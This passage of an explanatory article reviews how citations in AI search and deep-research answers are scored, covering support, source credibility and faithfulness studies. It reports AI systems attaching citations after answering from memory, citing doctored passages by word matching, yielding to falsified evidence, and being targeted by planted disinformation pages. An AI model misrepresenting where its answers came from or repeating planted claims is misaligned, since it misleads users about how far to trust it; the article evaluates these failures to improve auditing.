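The citations fully support claims 1, 2 and 4, so recall is 3/5, or 60%. Claim 3 fails because it has no citation, even though the biography would have supported it. Four of the six citations are useful: the blog for claim 1, the blog and the biography together for claim 2, and the history for claim 4. Precision is therefore 4/6, or 67%.

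### The 2023 audit and later results

Liu and colleagues used these scores in an early audit of AI search engines. In February and March 2023, they put 1,450 questions to each of four engines: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. Human annotators found that citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences on average, and that 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to.

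The recall average is a little misleading because YouChat scored only 11%, while the other three averaged 65%. Perplexity had the highest recall, at 69%, and Bing Chat had the highest precision, at 90%.

Bing Chat's answers also got the lowest ratings for usefulness, while YouChat's had the worst precision and the highest ratings. Liu and colleagues suspect this was because some engines copied closely from their sources. When someone asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied accurate but irrelevant sentences about biological evolution. Results from only four engines are weak evidence of a general trade-off, but they show that a system can get good citation scores with an unhelpful answer.

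Systems newer than the 2023 engines still often cite pages that don't support their claims. Onweller and colleagues tested 14 models as deep research agents. For the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the cited pages were relevant to the claim. But the pages supported the specific facts less often, from 39% of the time for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5.

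Support scores fell when the models could search more. As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's score fell from 79% to 17%, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80% to 58%. Onweller and colleagues attribute the drop to information overload. Their pairing rule may also have contributed, if longer reports had more uncited sentences for each link to cover. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) offers some support for the overload theory. It traced the mistakes in three research systems that divide work between several AI agents. In the two with stronger models, the main problem was the coordinating agent getting citations wrong, rather than lower-level agents making things up.

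Results for short answers vary widely. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examined Google's AI Overviews on medical questions and found that the cited pages supported 47% of the 12,175 statements it could score. By contrast, *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey, reports that Xu and colleagues found insufficient support for about 11% of 98,020 atomic claims. The systems, the questions and the counting rules can all affect these figures, so the difference between them is not a reliable measure of progress.

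### DeepTRACE

DeepTRACE examines citations more closely than recall and precision do. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues based it on an earlier study in which users of AI search identified 16 common problems. An AI grader (GPT-5 by default) splits each answer into statements and discards filler such as "That's a great question!" DeepTRACE then builds two grids, each with a row for every statement and a column for every source.

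The citation matrix has a 1 wherever a statement cites a source. The factual-support matrix has a 1 wherever the grader finds that a source supports a statement, whether or not the statement cites it. For the invented answer, the citation matrix has six 1s and the factual-support matrix has three: the blog for claim 1, the biography for claim 3 and the history for claim 4. Claim 2 has none because the grader considers each source separately, and no single source supports it.

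Comparing the grids produces most of the eight measures:

| Measure | How to calculate it | Invented answer |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided answer | On a debate question, whether the answer lacks points for one of the sides | Does not apply |
| Overconfident answer | Whether a one-sided answer also has the highest confidence rating, 5 out of 5 | Does not apply |
| Relevant statements | Relevant statements / all statements | 5/5 |
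| Uncited sources | Listed sources that no statement cites / all listed sources | 0/5 |
| Unsupported statements | Relevant statements that no listed source supports / all relevant statements | 2/5 |
| Source necessity | Fewest sources needed to cover every supported statement / all listed sources | 3/5 |
| Citation accuracy | Citations whose source supports the statement / all citations | 2/6 |
| Citation thoroughness | Accurate citations / all pairs in which a source supports a statement | 2/3 |

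Citation accuracy is a stricter version of citation precision. The measure of unsupported statements is more lenient than recall in one respect, because it counts claim 3 as supported even though the answer never cites the biography for it. The algorithm that Narayanan Venkit and colleagues use can overstate source necessity. If two pages each support the same two claims, one page is enough, but the algorithm can count both as necessary.

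The results below are from a later version of *DeepTRACE* by Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues and describe the systems as of 27 August 2025. The team asked each system 303 questions. Of these, 168 were about debated issues, such as why alternative energy can't replace fossil fuels, and 135 came from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology.

| System | One-sided answers | Unsupported statements | Citation accuracy | Citation thoroughness |
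|---|---|---|---|---|
| You.com search | 51.6% | 30.8% | 68.3% | 24.4% |
| Bing search | 48.7% | 23.1% | 65.8% | 20.5% |
| Perplexity search | 83.4% | 31.6% | 49.0% | 23.0% |
| GPT-4.5 search | 90.4% | 47.0% | 39.8% | 23.8% |
| GPT-5 search | 69.7% | 58.9% | 31.4% | 17.9% |
| GPT-5 deep research | 54.7% | 12.5% | 79.1% | 87.5% |
| YouChat deep research | 63.1% | 74.6% | 72.3% | 83.5% |
| YouChat ARI | 0.0% | 62.9% | 39.3% | 96.8% |
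| Perplexity deep research | 63.1% | 97.5% | 58.0% | 9.1% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8% | 90.2% | 62.1% | 13.2% |
| Gemini deep research | 80.1% | 53.6% | 50.3% | 27.1% |

Longer research did not reliably improve support. GPT-5 made far fewer unsupported statements in deep research mode than in ordinary search, but Perplexity made three times as many in its deep research mode as in its ordinary search. No system reached 90% citation accuracy, the level that Narayanan Venkit and colleagues consider acceptable. Listing more sources did not guarantee support either. YouChat ARI listed almost 200 per answer, but they did not support most of its relevant statements.

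Some of the numbers look odd. Perplexity's listed sources reportedly failed to support 97.5% of its relevant statements, which is hard to reconcile with 58% of its citations being accurate. This could happen if most of the accurate citations were attached to irrelevant statements, but the grader's instructions describe cited sentences as almost always relevant. GPT-5 deep research scored exactly 87.5% on relevant statements, source necessity and citation thoroughness, and exactly 12.5% on unsupported statements, even though these measures count different things. The text also gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 40.3%, ten percentage points below the figure in the table.

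The AI grader also adds uncertainty. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues compared its support labels with human ones on 100 examples and found a correlation of 0.62, which they call moderate. The large gaps between systems may well be real, but a difference of a few points is weak evidence that one system is better than another.

### How the rules change the score

The invented answer scored 60% for recall and 67% for precision under one set of rules. Other sensible rules give very different results for the same answer and pages.

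| Rule | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|
| Original rules | 3/5 = 60% | 4/6 = 67% |
| Read only the cited passage, not the whole page | 2/5 = 40% | 3/6 = 50% |
| Judge each source alone | 2/5 = 40% | 2/6 = 33% |
| Let any listed page support any claim | 4/5 = 80% | Does not apply |
| Don't require citations for common knowledge | 3/4 = 75% | 4/6 = 67% |
| Count only the claim that answers the question | 1/1 = 100% | 1/1 = 100% |

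If the evaluator reads only the cited passage, claim 4 fails, because the sentence about the recording studio is further down the page. Checking only the passage suits a product that shows users a short quotation, since many will read nothing else. Checking the whole page is fairer to the system, but a reader may have to search a long document for one sentence. The evaluator can record both results.

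It makes sense to read a claim's own citations together. Claim 2 fails if each source is judged alone, because neither page gives both dates. Liu and colleagues argue against penalizing a system for combining sources, and give the example of a sentence about two health benefits of cycling, with a different page supporting each. Splitting that sentence into atomic claims would solve the problem, but the claim about six years can't be split this way.

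An even more generous rule lets any listed page support any claim. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) gives its AI grader all of an overview's sources at once. Under this rule, claim 3 counts as supported because the biography supports it. The rule is reasonable if an overview lists its links in one block, but when links follow particular sentences, it misses those that are in the wrong place.

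Liu and colleagues require a citation for every statement about the world, even "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may be new to another. Exempting common knowledge would avoid cluttering an answer with links, but someone would have to decide what counts as common knowledge. The treatment of uncited statements can greatly affect an audit's results. *Does the Citation Matter?* excluded 4,996 uncited factual statements from its support rate, and counting them all as unsupported would lower the rate from 47% to 33%.

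Side claims affect the score because they often outnumber the direct answers in an answer. A mistake about the length of the tour hardly matters to a user who only wants to know when the museum opened, but it could matter more than the opening year to someone planning a visit. As with correctness, the direct answer should have its own score.

If the evaluator combines two rules, reading only the cited passages and judging each source alone, recall falls to 20% and precision to 17%. A support score is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator publishes the rules and applies the same ones to every system.

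### Full support for a false claim

Counting only the direct answer gives the invented overview a perfect score, even though that answer is false. The overview says the museum opened in 1987, but it opened in 1986. The claim still passes the test because the blog gives 1987, so the sentence "According to the travel blog, the museum opened in 1987" is true.

The test is meant to check only whether the sources support the answer. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately left truth and source quality to other measures, and Liu and colleagues warn that verifiability is not the same as factuality. *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025) defines a claim as fully supported if it must be true, assuming the source sentences are true.

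Suppose the model had learned the right year in training and wrote that the museum opened in 1986, five years after Marley died, but kept the same links. The first two claims would now be true, but the blog would contradict both. Under the original rules, recall would fall from 60% to 20% and precision from 67% to 17%. A developer who trained the system only to raise these scores would be teaching it to give the wrong year, 1987.

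## Judging whether the sources deserve to be believed

A page is good evidence for a claim if it would probably read differently if the claim were false. The Gleaner is very unlikely to have reported the Marley museum's opening in May 1986 if the museum had not opened. A blogger who visited decades later and wrote down a year from memory could easily have put 1987 whether or not it was right. Either page could fully support an answer, so checking for support doesn't show which page is better evidence.

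### How much a page should change a reader's mind

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, puts numbers on the difference. Suppose a reader starts at even odds that the museum opened in 1987, then finds a page that gives that year. The rule is

new odds = old odds × (chance that the page gives 1987 if that is the right year / chance that it does so if it isn't).

A weak page might give 1987 with probability 0.9 if that is the right year and 0.6 if it isn't, perhaps because the mistake has already spread online. A reader who starts at even odds should then move to 1.5 to 1, or 60% sure that 1987 is right. A strong page might have the same 0.9 probability of giving 1987 if it is right, but only a 0.05 probability if it is wrong. That difference alone raises the odds to 18 to 1, or about 95%.

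A second page helps only if it is independent of the first, meaning that someone who already knows whether the claim is true could not predict one page's content any better by reading the other. If the second page copies the first, it will give 1987 whether or not that year is correct, so it should not change a reader's confidence in the claim.

| Evidence on whether the museum opened in 1987 | Odds | Belief in 1987 |
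|---|---|---|
| One weak page gives 1987 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| One strong page gives 1987 | 18 to 1 | 95% |
| Two independent weak pages give 1987 | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |
| Two weak pages give 1987, with an even chance that the second copied the first | 1.8 to 1 | 64% |
| Two weak pages give 1987, and the second certainly copied the first | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| One weak page gives 1987 and one strong page gives 1986 | 1 to 12 | 8% |

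With these invented probabilities, it takes about seven independent weak pages to match the evidence from one strong page. Few of the pages an overview cites for a date are likely to be independent.

The calculations also assume that the system didn't choose the page because the page agreed with the answer. Some systems write the answer first and look for sources afterwards. Suppose one writes 1987 and then searches ten independent strong pages for a match. If 1987 is wrong, there is a 40% chance that at least one of the ten gives that date. A link found this way should raise the reader's belief only to about 71%, even though the page is as good as before. With ten weak pages, the system is almost certain to find a match whether or not 1987 is right, so the link should not raise the reader's belief at all.

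### A true answer is true whatever it cites

The quality of a source doesn't change whether an answer is correct. An overview that gives 1986 is right whether it links to the Gleaner, a blog or nothing, and an evaluator with an answer key should give it full marks for correctness. But a reader has no key and can't tell which claims are false. Of 1,000 claims that start at even odds, about 400 are false if each has one weak page behind it, and about 50 if each has one strong page.

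The objection is harder to answer if the reader has other grounds for trust. If a system is right on 95% of questions like this one, the odds that its answer is correct are 19 to 1 before the reader checks any sources, and a weak source hardly changes them. So a correct answer with weak sources can still deserve as much trust as the system's record justifies. But most users don't know that record, or whether it covers questions about Jamaican museums.

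Readers can also easily count the same evidence twice. If the overview took its year from the blog, the two are only one source for that year, and their agreement is no reason to trust the answer more.

### What to ask about a page

Nobody knows the exact probabilities, so an evaluator has to estimate them from the information the page contains about itself. Six questions cover most of what the evaluator needs to consider.

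| Question | What makes the page stronger | The museum case |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote it, and how do they know? | A named author who saw the event or the records | A local reporter could attend the opening; a later visitor has to rely on someone else |
| Is it primary or derived? | A record or report from the time, or a clear reference to one | The Gleaner's report is primary; Wikipedia is derived, so its references matter more than its text |
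| When did they write it? | A date that suits the question | A page from 1986 is ideal for the opening year and useless for today's ticket price |
| Do they gain if people believe it? | No stake in this particular claim | The museum has little reason to misstate its opening year, but every reason to call itself unmissable |
| Does it depend on another cited page? | Its own access to the facts | A blog that took its year from Wikipedia adds nothing to Wikipedia |
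| Is it fit for this claim? | Knowledge of this exact matter | Cedella Marley's post is good evidence of her visit and none of the opening date |

A primary source isn't always the better one. A company's press release is a primary source for what the company claims about its product, but an independent laboratory's tests are better evidence of whether the product works. A good review of 30 medical trials is a derived source, but it usually deserves more belief than any single trial.

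Independence takes the most work to establish. The evaluator has to trace references back to pages whose authors had their own access to the facts, and count only those pages. Identical wording, photographs or footnotes suggest copying. Shared mistakes are especially strong evidence of it. Two pages may both give 1986 because it's true, but two that misspell a name in the same way probably have a common origin. If the references can't be traced back far enough, it is safer to treat the pages as one source. OpenAI required two different websites for each SimpleQA answer, but these may still amount to one source.

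### Rating the site or judging the page

Large studies usually look up a rating for the whole domain, such as nytimes.com, instead of asking six questions of every page. *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, by Haofei Xu and colleagues at Washington University in St. Louis, uses a score from 0 to 1 that combines several expert and crowd ratings of news sites. Reuters gets 1.000, the New York Times 0.859 and Facebook 0.407. The scores cover 11,520 domains, and anyone can repeat the lookup and get the same result.

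The score is the same for everything on a site, with a few exceptions such as Facebook's own news page, which gets 0.833. Cedella Marley's photographs and a stranger's rumour on the same site would both get 0.407. The score also can't settle a disagreement between two respectable sites. One overview in the audit described *Good Grief* as Dan Levy's 2024 debut as a feature film director. A cited Netflix page dated the film to 2024, and the Hollywood Reporter dated it to 2023. The two may have meant different releases, but an evaluator would have to read them to find out.

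Many sites also have no rating. The list covered 60% of the links in the overviews and 49% of the ordinary results on the first page of the same searches. Among the rated links, those in the overviews averaged 0.732 and the ordinary results 0.611, so Google seems to choose better sources for its overviews than for its result list. Xu and colleagues then repeated the comparison with a measure based on how news sites link to each other. On the links that both measures covered, the overviews scored only 0.005 higher than the ordinary results on the original measure, and there was no clear difference on the link-based one.

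The larger advantage therefore seems to come mostly from sites the second measure leaves out. Social media may explain much of it, since unvetted user posts and videos made up 14% of links in overviews but 41% of ordinary results. Citing fewer of these posts and videos is an improvement, but a smaller one than choosing better reporting.

Reading the page can reveal an anonymous author, an old date or a missing reference. But it is slow, and a tidy page of invented facts can look credible. A reasonable compromise is to start from the site's rating and adjust it for what the page contains.

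### SourceBench

In *SourceBench*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026) judged source pages, partly because citations can raise readers' trust even when nobody opens them. They took 100 questions from five existing datasets: 20 each on shopping, multi-step research, fact-checking and debates, and 20 everyday questions from Quora. They put these to 12 systems (eight language models with search, three AI search tools and Google) and collected 3,996 sources.

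An AI grader scored each page from 1 to 5 on eight criteria: relevance, factual accuracy, neutrality, freshness, author accountability, owner accountability, domain reputation and layout clarity. The first three count one and a half times as much as the others. GPT-5 scored 89.1 out of 100, Grok 4.1 Fast 83.4 and the search tool Gensee 81.8. The other nine systems scored between 78.3 and 81.5, with Google in seventh place.

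One of the researchers, Yiying Zhang, is also affiliated with GenseeAI, whose tool ranked third. Gensee ranked that high because of its relevance score, the highest of all 12. Relevance is useful to someone searching, but a relevant page can still be wrong, and a clear layout is even weaker evidence of accuracy. Without those two criteria, and with the other six weighted equally, GPT-5 and Grok keep their places, Gensee falls to seventh, and its rival Exa rises from sixth to third. The ranking is therefore a poor guide to which system's sources deserve belief, though none of this is evidence of foul play.

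A follow-up experiment has a similar problem. Jin and colleagues gave Gensee and the lowest-ranked tool, Tavily, to two versions of a DeepSeek model, one of which reasons before it answers. The simpler version with Gensee scored 76.0 and the reasoning version with Tavily scored 75.8. They conclude that good search can replace advanced reasoning. But these scores don't match the formula behind the main results, which gives 85.4 and 85.6 and so reverses the order. The 0.2-point gap is too small to support a conclusion either way.

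They also conclude that source quality strongly affects answer quality. Across the nine systems that wrote answers, the correlation between the overall source score and accuracy on the research questions is about 0.77. Without GPT-5, which came first on both, it falls to about 0.30. GPT-4o had the fourth-best sources of all 12 systems but the worst answers of the nine. Good sources may well help, but nine systems are too few to measure how much.

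The grader is a further weakness. Two graduate students scored 45 pages by hand for comparison, but the examples in the grader's instructions came from those same pages, which probably makes the grader look more accurate than it is. The average errors are supposed to be within half a point, but the reported error for freshness is 0.91. None of the eight criteria covers whether the sources are independent of one another, so five polished pages based on one press release would score as well as five separate investigations.

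### Chat assistants and debunked claims

For *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Ivan Vykopal and colleagues chose 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked, 20 on each of five topics: health, climate change, US politics, the Russia–Ukraine war and local issues. They wrote six prompts for each claim, three from a user who wants to check the claim and three from a user who believes it and wants confirmation. This made 600 conversations with each assistant, which they held in the second half of 2025 through the same web pages that ordinary users see.

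The team rated most sites with Media Bias/Fact Check, which covers about 8,000 domains, and treated government sites and research publications as credible. It then split each reply into claims and had an AI grader check them against the credible and non-credible sources separately.

| Assistant | Citations to credible sites | Citations to non-credible sites | Claims that any cited source supports | Claims that credible sources support | Claims that non-credible sources support |
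|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.2% | 2.3% | 82.8% | 77.3% | 1.2% |
| GPT-5 | 71.4% | 2.0% | 84.5% | 75.5% | 1.4% |
| Perplexity | 86.3% | 0.7% | 86.0% | 81.1% | 0.1% |
| Qwen Chat | 80.0% | 1.1% | 74.1% | 71.6% | 1.0% |

GPT-5 had slightly better overall support than GPT-4o but slightly less support from credible sources. The two measures aren't quite comparable, though. On health, credible sources reportedly supported 80.8% of Qwen Chat's claims, while all its sources together supported only 77.3%. That is impossible if both are shares of the same claims, so subtracting one from the other won't show how many claims depended on weak sites.

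Perplexity did best here, while its Sonar Pro model came tenth of 12 in SourceBench, but the two evaluations used different products, questions and measures. Perplexity also cited few sources, about six per conversation compared with 20 for GPT-5. At least one disinformation site appeared in 15% of GPT-5's conversations and 3.5% of Perplexity's. For a user who opens every link, the share of conversations with such a site is more informative than the share of citations that lead to one.

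The user's attitude made little difference. GPT-4o's share of non-credible citations was 1.8% for users who wanted to check a claim and 2.7% for those who believed it, but the margins of error overlap. Perplexity's share was slightly lower for believers. GPT-5 cited credible sites 86% of the time in the 58 conversations where it automatically switched to a slower "thinking" mode, compared with 70% in the others. However, the questions that triggered the switch may have had better sources available.

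These rates probably overstate how credible the assistants' sources usually are. Fact-checkers had already written about every claim, and their articles made up 35% of Perplexity's citations and 27% of GPT-4o's. Most questions people ask have no such article. Vykopal and colleagues also left unrated sites out of the credibility rates, so an assistant could cite many obscure pages without lowering its score.

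### The Washington University audit

The largest of these studies covers Google's AI Overviews. Over 40 days in March and April 2026, Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending searches and got an overview for 7,583 of them, or 13.7%. When the search was a question, an overview appeared 65% of the time. The team saved the pages behind the links and split the overviews into 98,020 claims. An AI grader then compared each claim with all the pages its overview cited.

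The cited pages supported 89.0% of the claims. The other 11.0% were claims that no cited page mentioned (7.0%), that a page contradicted (2.7%), or on which the pages conflicted (1.4%). The cited pages supported every claim in only 41.9% of the overviews.

WashU (2026), the university's own summary, describes the 11% as an upper limit. The true figure could be lower, partly because the team didn't read posts on Facebook, Reddit, YouTube and similar sites. If those posts supported every unsupported claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5%. Weather pages also changed before the team could save them, which is why only 48% of claims on climate topics passed.

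"Upper limit" is still too strong. Letting any cited page support any claim favors Google. People also checked only 40 of the claims marked as supported, and found the marking too lenient on two of them. The searches were also unusual, since more than half were about sport.

Xu and colleagues also conclude that source quality and support are "largely independent", and that better sources alone wouldn't produce better-supported claims. They don't report a direct test of this. The closest result is a correlation of 0.313 across the 19 topics between support and how often overviews appear, which doesn't measure source quality. The correlation isn't statistically significant, though 19 topics are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

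The published figures suggest that the two may be related. Support was highest for health, politics, science, business and hobbies, and all five had above-average source scores. Shopping and education were below average on both, even after the team removed searches for live information such as school closures. The team also warns that more reliance on user posts would reduce support, which is hard to reconcile with the two being independent. A proper test would take overviews on the same topic and compare each one's average source score with the share of its claims that its sources support.

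Separate scores would be useful even if they turned out to be strongly correlated, just as doctors measure both height and weight although the two are correlated.

### False pages planted on purpose

Some people publish false pages so that AI systems will find and repeat them. They can put the same story on many websites so that search tools may return several copies and a model may count them as independent sources. The pages would exist whether or not the story was true, so by Bayes' rule no number of them should change a reader's belief. A system that counts matching pages will wrongly treat each copy as more evidence for the story.

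For claims about the Russia–Ukraine war, Vykopal and colleagues found about 130 citations of disinformation sources across the four assistants. Roughly three-quarters led to outlets tied to Russian propaganda, such as News Pravda. Disinformation sources made up a small share of all citations, and a reply may link to one only to show where a rumour began. An audit should therefore record both whether a reply cites such a source and whether it repeats the false claim.

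Site ratings are a weak defence against new sites, because someone has to find a site before they can rate it. Until then, a study that ignores unrated domains will miss it. Asking how the author knows and where the story first appeared is more useful, although a forger can invent a reporter too. Subjects that few reliable people write about are probably the most exposed. GPT-4o, Perplexity and Qwen Chat all had their lowest credibility rates on local claims, where good sources are harder to find.

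### When the evidence contradicts what the model learned

A model that learned the right answer in training may still retrieve a page that contradicts it. How much the page should change the model's answer depends on how reliable the page is. Suppose a model assigns a 90% probability to the museum having opened in 1986 and 10% to 1987. A weak page that gives 1987 should raise the probability of that year to 14%, while a strong one should raise it to 67%, enough to change the answer.

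In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, most of them small or old by current standards. They first asked each model several times, without evidence, whether a claim was true, and counted the model as confident if it always gave the same verdict. They then showed it evidence that GPT-4o had falsified if the verdict was right, or the accurate evidence if the verdict was wrong. The table covers the confident verdicts.

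| Model | Gave up a right verdict after false evidence | Corrected a wrong verdict after accurate evidence |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28% | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44% | 44% |
| Phi-4 | 51% | 43% |
| Mistral 7B | 28% | 26% |
| Qwen3-32B | 49% | 30% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60% | 25% |
| Llama 3 8B | 70% | 31% |

Only DeepSeek-V3 was clearly more likely to correct a mistake after accurate evidence than to give up a truth after false evidence. Llama 3 8B was more than twice as likely to give up a truth as to correct a mistake. The two columns cover different claims, and the ones a model gets confidently wrong may be harder. Mistral's figures also depend on few claims, because it was rarely confident.

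The models generally accepted news from after their training more readily than corrections to entrenched mistakes about older facts. This is somewhat reassuring for questions such as whether Hulk Hogan has died, where the model's knowledge is out of date and a recent page should override it.

Sun and colleagues varied whether the evidence was true, but not how credible its source was. A test of source credibility would show a model the same wrong year twice, once on an anonymous blog and once in a newspaper's archive, and count how often the model replaced its own answer with that year in each case.

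## Examining the reasoning and the use made of the evidence

A system could find the Gleaner's report, link to it, and still have taken the year 1986 from memory. It could also write out reasoning that doesn't lead to 1986. In both cases the answer would still pass the checks on correctness, support and source quality. An evaluator has to examine how the system used its evidence and whether its written reasoning is sound to find these faults.

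### Whether the source shaped the answer

A citation is faithful only if the cited document influenced the claim as well as supporting it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025, the published version of their 2024 paper) illustrates the difference with the question "What is the capital of Germany?" One retrieved document states that the capital is Berlin, and another that Berlin has the best nightlife. If the model answers "Berlin" because of the document about the capital, a link to that document is faithful. If the model produces the answer from its training and then searches for a document that matches, the same link is post-rationalised, even though the document supports the answer. A model that only matches words might also link to the nightlife document because it contains "Berlin". That link would be post-rationalised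 too, and the document would not support the answer.

A reader can't tell a faithful link from a post-rationalised one, because the answer and the page are the same in both cases. Telling them apart usually takes an experiment. No experiment is needed if the system writes its answer before searching for sources, since a page found afterwards can't have influenced the answer.

Wallat and colleagues propose two tests. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should change its answer or get it from somewhere else. If someone adds irrelevant documents, the citations should stay the same as long as the answer does.

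For the museum question, a developer could change 1986 to 1984 in a saved copy of the Gleaner's report and run the system again. If the answer changes to 1984, it depends on the page. If the system still answers 1986 and links to the altered page, it is attaching the link without regard to the text. If it answers 1986 and drops the link, the result is ambiguous, because the model may have relied on the original page and used its memory only because the altered page looked wrong.

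The page's effect on the answer can also be partial, which a label of "faithful" or "unfaithful" doesn't show. Suppose the model gives 1986 in 60 of 100 runs without the page and in 95 of 100 runs with it. The page clearly made that answer more likely, but in most of those 95 runs the model would probably have given it anyway.

### The experiment with planted names

Wallat and colleagues tested what happens when irrelevant text is among the sources. They used Command-R+, a model that Cohere released in 2024 and had trained specifically to answer from documents. They took 1,444 real questions with answers in Wikipedia and gave the model five passages for each. The experiment had four steps:

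1. The model answered each question with citations. Asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, it answered Carl Weathers and cited two passages.
2. The team copied the cited words, in this case "Carl Weathers", onto the end of a different passage. One such passage was about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, and it now broke off in the middle of a Nixon quotation with the actor's name.
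3. The model answered the question again with the doctored passage among its sources.
4. If the same words came back in the new answer, the team checked whether the model now cited the doctored passage for them.

It did in the *Rocky* example, and it listed Nixon's speech alongside the two original passages. The overall results depended heavily on which passage the team had doctored.

| Doctored passage | Questions tested | Same words came back | Model cited the doctored passage |
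|---|---|---|---|
| Random, on another subject | 1,344 | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| Relevant, but not cited the first time | 702 | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| Cited the first time for something else | 829 | 525 | 290 (55%) |

Wallat and colleagues write in their abstract that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness. That figure is the share of one kind of doctored passage that Command-R+ cited (273 of 476), not the share of all its citations that are post-rationalised.

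A simpler explanation for the result is that the model took the answer from the two original passages, then added a link to every other passage that contained the name. The original links would then be faithful, and the extra one would be a bad citation. An ordinary support check would catch it, because Nixon's speech does not support any claim about *Rocky*. The experiment is good evidence that Command-R+ often cites by matching words, but it doesn't measure how often links to pages that do support the answer are post-rationalised, which no other check can detect.

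The team checked whether the doctored passages could have supplied the answers. They reran the cases in which the model had cited a doctored passage, giving it only that passage. The model repeated its original answer word for word in 14–21% of cases, compared with roughly 30–40% when it was given only the passages it had originally cited. Most of the doctored passages therefore probably lacked the information needed. But 30–40% is surprisingly low, because a model that used those passages properly or could answer without them should have repeated itself much more often. Unstable wording may therefore be adding a lot of noise.

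Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that the study is small and call for tests on more models. Results from one 2024 model, run in a compressed version, are weak evidence about the systems people use now.

### Swapping the evidence

A later study, *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (Canedo, 2026), replaced the evidence altogether. It tested six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 125 questions about facts in a knowledge graph, a database of short three-part facts such as "Sungkyunkwan University, country, South Korea". The models typically received 50 of these facts per question. In the main version, they had to answer from those facts alone and list the ones they used.

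Canedo then gave the models the facts for a different question. The average answer score, where 1 is a perfect match with the reference answers, fell from 0.579 to 0.005. Canedo attributes the near-zero score to models declining to answer, which is what a system should do when its sources don't contain the answer.

When the instructions also let the models use their own knowledge, giving them the wrong facts lowered the score only from 0.627 to 0.231. The remaining score came almost entirely from memory, since the models scored 0.551 on questions they could answer without any facts and 0.006 on the rest. A citation is therefore most informative about where an answer came from when the model couldn't have known the answer already. To test whether a system uses its sources, an evaluator should ask about recent or private information.

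Canedo also scores the evidence separately from the answer, as the share of the facts a model lists that were among those supplied. The two scores can move in opposite directions. Asking the models to list their evidence before answering raised the evidence score by 0.028 but lowered the answer score by 0.021. Of the seven formats Canedo compared for writing out the facts, Turtle had the best answer score (0.589) and the worst evidence score (0.796). Five of the formats were within 0.01 of each other on answers, so a developer who looked only at answer scores could have chosen the format with the worst evidence score for almost no gain in answer score.

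A model could get full marks on Canedo's second score, "evidence faithfulness", by answering from memory and copying out any fact from the supplied list. The score therefore doesn't measure whether the cited fact influenced the answer, or even supports it. When Canedo replaced the facts that the answer didn't need with irrelevant ones, the answer score barely changed, but the evidence score fell from 0.914 to 0.888. Canedo attributes the fall to models citing irrelevant facts more often. But those facts were in the supplied list, so by the stated definition citing them should have counted in the models' favour.

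### Whether a reader should care

One reasonable objection is that none of this matters to a reader, because a citation is there to let people check the claim. If the Gleaner's report is real, credible and gives 1986, it supports the date equally well whether the model read it before answering or found it afterwards. Similarly, a historian who remembers a date and then looks up a reference for the footnote hasn't done anything wrong.

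The objection is mostly right for a single answer that the reader checks. The main exception is a system that searches for pages that agree with its answer and ignores those that don't, because it can find a supporting link for almost any answer. A careful reader can make up for this by looking for pages that disagree.

The objection is weaker when readers don't open the link. They may see a newspaper's name and trust the answer as they would trust the newspaper. Wallat and colleagues want users to be able to judge an answer by the credibility of its sources, which makes sense only if the answer came from those sources. But they admit that the effect of misleading citations on trust still needs testing.

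Whether an answer comes from the model's memory or from the cited pages matters most to people who judge or maintain the system. If the answers come from memory, better pages won't improve them, and correcting a wrong page won't correct the answer. The system may look well sourced on old facts and then fail on something recent, such as Hulk Hogan's death. Wallat and colleagues suggest that a system name "model memory" as its source when it answers from memory. This would be more honest than linking to a page the model didn't use, but a developer would first need a reliable way to tell when the model is answering from memory.

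### Finding the first false step

Many answers also come with written reasoning. To check it, an evaluator numbers the steps, finds the first false one, and asks whether the conclusion depends on it. Suppose a system answers the museum question like this:

1. Bob Marley died in May 1981.
2. He was 38 years old.
3. The museum opened on the fifth anniversary of his death.
4. So it opened in May 1986.

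Step 2 is false, because Marley was 36. But no later step uses his age, so the evaluator can cross out step 2 and still get 1986 from steps 1 and 3. Now suppose that step 1 gives 1982 and step 3 gives the fourth anniversary. The answer is still 1986, but only because the two mistakes cancel out, and the evaluator can't cross out either step and still reach that answer.

The evaluator should therefore ask whether the other steps justify the answer without the false one. Checking whether the answer is true doesn't help, because a bad argument can reach a true answer by luck.

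Finding the false step takes clear rules. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, used these when they labelled solutions to physics problems:

- A wrong equation, number, physical law or assumption about the problem counts as an error, even if the solution later corrects it or never uses it.
- Trying an approach and abandoning it is fine, but a false claim made along the way still counts.
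- Leaving out a proof doesn't count unless the claim itself is false.

In one example from Yeadon and colleagues, the problem states that a body falls from height *R*. Step 2 of the solution gives the height as 2*R*, and step 7 contains a separate mistake that determines the numerical answer. Their rule is to mark the first false step, here step 2, because it is harder to agree on which mistake made the answer wrong. But an evaluator who records only the first false step will treat a slip about Marley's age as seriously as a failed argument.

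### Right answers with mistakes in them

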